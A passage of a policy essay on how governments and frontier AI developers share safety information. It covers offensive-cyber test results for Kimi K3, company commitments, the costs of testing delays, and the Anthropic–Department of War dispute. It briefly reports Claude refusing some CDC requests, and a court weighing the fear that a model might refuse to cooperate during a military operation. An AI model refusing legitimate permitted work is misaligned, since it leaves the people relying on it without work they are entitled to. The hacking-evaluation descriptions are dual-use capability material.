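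The lag may be longer for particular skills. When CAISI and UK AISI tested the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was well behind the best closed models at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe two tests. The first was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. In the second test, on 41 recent flaws in a browser's software, the best closed models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 in none.

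This comparison probably understates how useful Kimi K3 would be to a criminal. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to see the most those models could do. An ordinary customer would face refusals and might lose the account, whereas nobody can ban a person who has downloaded a model. Even a one-in-ten success rate may be enough, since ten independent attempts would give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company costs about £65. It also found that current models' attacks are noisy and fairly easy to detect, so a well-run company might notice the first attempt and stop the attacker before the tenth.

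A few months is enough time to patch important software or update the programs that screen DNA orders, if officials know what to prepare for. After that, their channel with the closed developer becomes less useful, because some of the people worth watching will have moved to models that no company monitors.

### Who can check either side

In biology, security agencies were worried about publication. Snyder and colleagues point out that once someone publishes the genetic sequence of a new virus that could cause a pandemic, nobody can remove it from the internet. But publication also let thousands of unpaid scientists review the papers that alarmed officials, and let other laboratories repeat the experiments to find out whether the danger was real.

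AI developers usually treat their models, many test results and their internal use of the models as trade secrets. Outsiders can query a released model but can't see how it behaves without safeguards, and they may not know an unreleased model exists. Internal use is particularly hard to observe, as Australia found with the unreleased OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal.

The agencies also keep information secret. The NSA's director applies a classified threshold, the White House has kept its testing framework private, and CAISI has largely stopped publishing.

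Suppose a developer announces that government testers found nothing alarming in its new model. A university researcher can't repeat the tests, because only the developer has the model without its safeguards and only the agency has the test questions. An official who thinks the announcement is misleading may be unable to say why without revealing something classified. The agency and the developer can't fully check each other either. The agency relies on the developer to supply the right version and disclose any weaknesses it knows about, while the developer has to take the agency's word that a threat is real.

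An auditor with access to both sides could do better. The inspector general's audit of the FBI's Coordinators is a useful model, but there seems to be no comparable public audit of the government's work with AI developers. Such an audit would be worth having, and the auditors could leave out anything that would help an attacker.

### What the companies promise to share

Without such an audit, outsiders have to rely mainly on what the companies publish about themselves. Two studies from 2025 examined this systematically.

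*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made in 2023 and 2024, using 30 yes-or-no questions. Four of the questions were about sharing information: whether the company shares it with other companies, whether it does so with governments, whether it has joined a forum for the purpose, and whether that forum passes on information about risks. A company scored a point only if its own public documents showed that it had kept the commitment. The average score across all the commitments was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

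Under this method, a company that briefed the FBI every month but never mentioned it in public would get no credit for sharing with the government. The researchers acknowledge this and add that companies may not be free to disclose what they have told an agency. The scores are therefore a better guide to what outsiders can confirm than to what companies do. Even so, a company could say how many reports it made in a year without revealing their contents. The researchers suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish an account of what they have done.

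The July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so they would not have applied if a company in second place had released a model that only matched the leader's. When eight more companies signed that September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

The other study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' written plans for managing severe risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding for a young industry, but a company that had adopted the best practices of all its rivals would have scored 54%.

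Most of the frameworks use vague wording like xAI's "may". This is a bigger problem for a security agency than the low marks, because officials can't tell whether a company would contact them. Several companies also measure risk against what their competitors have already released, so if one releases something dangerous, the others may feel entitled to do the same.

California has given these documents some legal force. Its law SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer can hardly violate a statement that it "may" do something, so the law could encourage vaguer promises.

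### What a month's delay costs

The developers' commercial interests affect how much testing they will accept. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has an annual run rate of $47 billion, meaning that it would earn this much in a year at its current pace. It expects a new model to add 10%, or $4.7 billion a year. If the government asks it to hold the model back for the 30 days in the June order, or for the 90 in the earlier draft, the developer forgoes:

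$4.7 billion × 30/365 ≈ $390 million

$4.7 billion × 90/365 ≈ $1.16 billion

These figures are an upper bound on the sales lost during the delay. They are calculated as if all the extra customers would arrive on the first day, although they would arrive over weeks or months. They also treat the whole testing period as a delay to the launch, but a developer is often still running its own tests during that time. Some customers will also buy later. The lost profit is smaller still, because the developer saves the cost of running the model for customers during the delay.

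The calculation leaves out customers who switch to a rival and stay. If a competitor launches during the 30 days, the developer could lose some of its business for years. It may therefore care less about the length of the delay than about whether its competitors have to wait too. DNA companies that screen have much the same problem with sellers who don't.

One day's delay in testing costs about $13 million in this example, more than CAISI's entire yearly allocation as reported by the Associated Press. If more staff could shorten each review by even a day or two, a larger budget would save the industry more than it cost. By contrast, California's maximum fine for a single violation is about 11 minutes' revenue for a company of this size.

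### Why companies cooperate anyway

Government contracts are the most obvious reason for a developer to cooperate, though their direct value can be small. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That is at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the revenue in the example above. The indirect value is greater because thousands of companies supply the department and may want to use the same model in their work for it.

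Government testing can also improve a developer's reputation, since a bank or hospital that is nervous about AI may be more willing to buy a model that government experts have examined. But developers have a commercial reason to exaggerate, because a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking advertises the model. Woodward and Rogoyski note how heavily the developers depend on investors and suggest that some of their announcements might count as "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt", an old term for using alarm to sell products. This suspicion is reasonable, and it is a good argument for giving agencies access to the model as well as a briefing, so that they can test the developer's claims themselves.

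Companies and agencies such as the NSA agree most closely about theft, because neither wants a foreign state to copy a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. Most companies have shown the public little about how they protect their models. In the study of 16 companies, the average score on the White House commitment to secure model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but few could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service without help from an intelligence agency.

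Developers can also influence the rules by taking part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the White House's draft framework, an opportunity that smaller companies apparently didn't have.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department (also called the Department of War) is the best available test of whether a government can be a developer's customer, adversary and security partner at once.

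The department was a satisfied customer at first. The facts here come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the department cleared Anthropic to support top secret projects, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, but ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the department used the model.

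In autumn 2025, the Department of War asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. For three months, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

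Hegseth met Anthropic on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department or the department's affiliates. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because he would be declaring the company a danger in one case and essential in the other.

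Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even non-military business. The department made the formal designation in early March under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designation under each law in a separate court on March 9, and the courts disagreed.

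In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. They had also backed away from their main technical argument, that Anthropic could get into Claude through a back door after the military had installed it. Their remaining argument was that the department didn't trust a company that was increasingly hostile in the press.

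The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The law in the California case concerned the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, whereas this law covers "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The majority concluded that the government didn't have to show bad intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. They accepted the department's fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

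On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raised no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it probably would. For now the designation stands, but it is narrower than Hegseth's original ban. A contractor may have to keep Claude out of its work for the department, but can generally keep using it elsewhere.

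The department has a reasonable case for changing suppliers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company shouldn't keep control over lawful uses of its AI when that AI is critical to military missions. Michael put the argument more bluntly on CNBC on November 20. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic wouldn't let its software be used to develop weapons, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Even Judge Lin agreed that the department could buy its AI from any supplier it liked. But it could do that without a designation, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

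### Did the security partnership survive?

The government and Anthropic stayed in contact throughout their dispute. Just after the designation, the department was still pursuing a contract and told the company "we are very close here". Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview while it was suing them, and by May it had an updated testing agreement with CAISI. That month Michael described Mythos as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the military also used Claude to support its operations in the Iran war after the contract talks collapsed.

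A government can apparently fill all three roles at once, at least when it badly wants something the company has. Anthropic could also afford the fight. The company estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19. A smaller developer with an ordinary model might have lost the contract and its security contacts, and then gone out of business.

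It is much less clear that candour survived. When Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, as any supplier would, and the government later used the incident against the company in court. Amodei had also told Michael frankly by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. At a hearing in May, one of the appeals judges cited the model's unpredictability as a reason for the department to worry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judge may not have had Amodei's emails in mind, but a company lawyer who reads both the emails and the judge's remark will be less inclined to let an engineer send a similar email.

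Aviation has partly solved this problem. According to Snyder and colleagues, the Federal Aviation Administration has made a point since 2015 of treating honest mistakes as problems to fix, while still punishing misconduct. They credit this approach with helping to keep accident rates falling, though other factors could also have contributed. The government could similarly promise AI developers that, in contract disputes, it won't use what they tell safety testers. The promise would have to bind the department that buys the models as well as the body that tests them, since Trump's order in February applied to every agency.

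The lawsuits benefited outsiders by making public the emails, the memorandum and the terms of use, which neither side was otherwise likely to publish.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, already a worry with DNA companies, would take a different form at CAISI and UK AISI, which don't write rules. They might test models too gently or routinely accept the companies' view of which dangers matter. The small number of developers makes this more likely, because officials who regularly learn about frontier models from the same five companies may start to think as the companies do. The FBI ran less risk of this with biologists, who were numerous and disagreed with one another.

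Large companies may also welcome requirements that small ones can't meet. Anthropic could wait 18 months for a security clearance, but a start-up might run out of money first. The usual reply is that requirements should depend on a model's capabilities, so a small company with a harmless model would have none to meet. That works if the capability threshold is sensible, but it is hard to judge whether it is while the threshold is classified.

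There is some evidence against capture so far. UK AISI published the embarrassing results on Mythos 5 even though it depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access. The US government excluded Anthropic from military contracts and forced it to withdraw its best models, so it can hardly be under Anthropic's control. It could still be too close to some of Anthropic's rivals, and the secrecy around the testing framework would make that hard to detect.

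People moving between government and industry raise a related worry. Paul Nakasone, who directed the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. A former director knows which official to call about a foreign attack, which could considerably improve a company's security. But officials may also return his calls faster than a competitor's, and serving officials who hope for similar jobs have a reason to be agreeable to the company. Moves from industry into government are useful too, because a government testing body needs people who have built such models. Waiting periods and a public record of meetings would limit the favours while keeping the expertise.

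### Unequal treatment of rivals

Favouritism may be a more immediate danger than capture. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and those suppliers would gain from Anthropic's exclusion. Any developer that holds out risks losing business to a rival that accepts the terms.

In October, 17 former national security officials asked the appeals court to reconsider. In their brief, quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that the ruling would let governments "punish any company that falls out of favor" and would discourage developers from adopting safeguards. The group included officials from both parties, several of whom had served in Democratic administrations. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting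 Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could now use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose restrictions get in its way.

The government can reply that it treated Anthropic differently because Anthropic behaved differently from other suppliers. Hegseth's January memorandum applied the same contract term to every AI supplier, which counts in his favour. The penalty is harder to defend as a general rule, since Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of one company. Hegseth said no other supplier had raised the same objections, so no other case shows whether the department would penalise a company it liked better for raising them.
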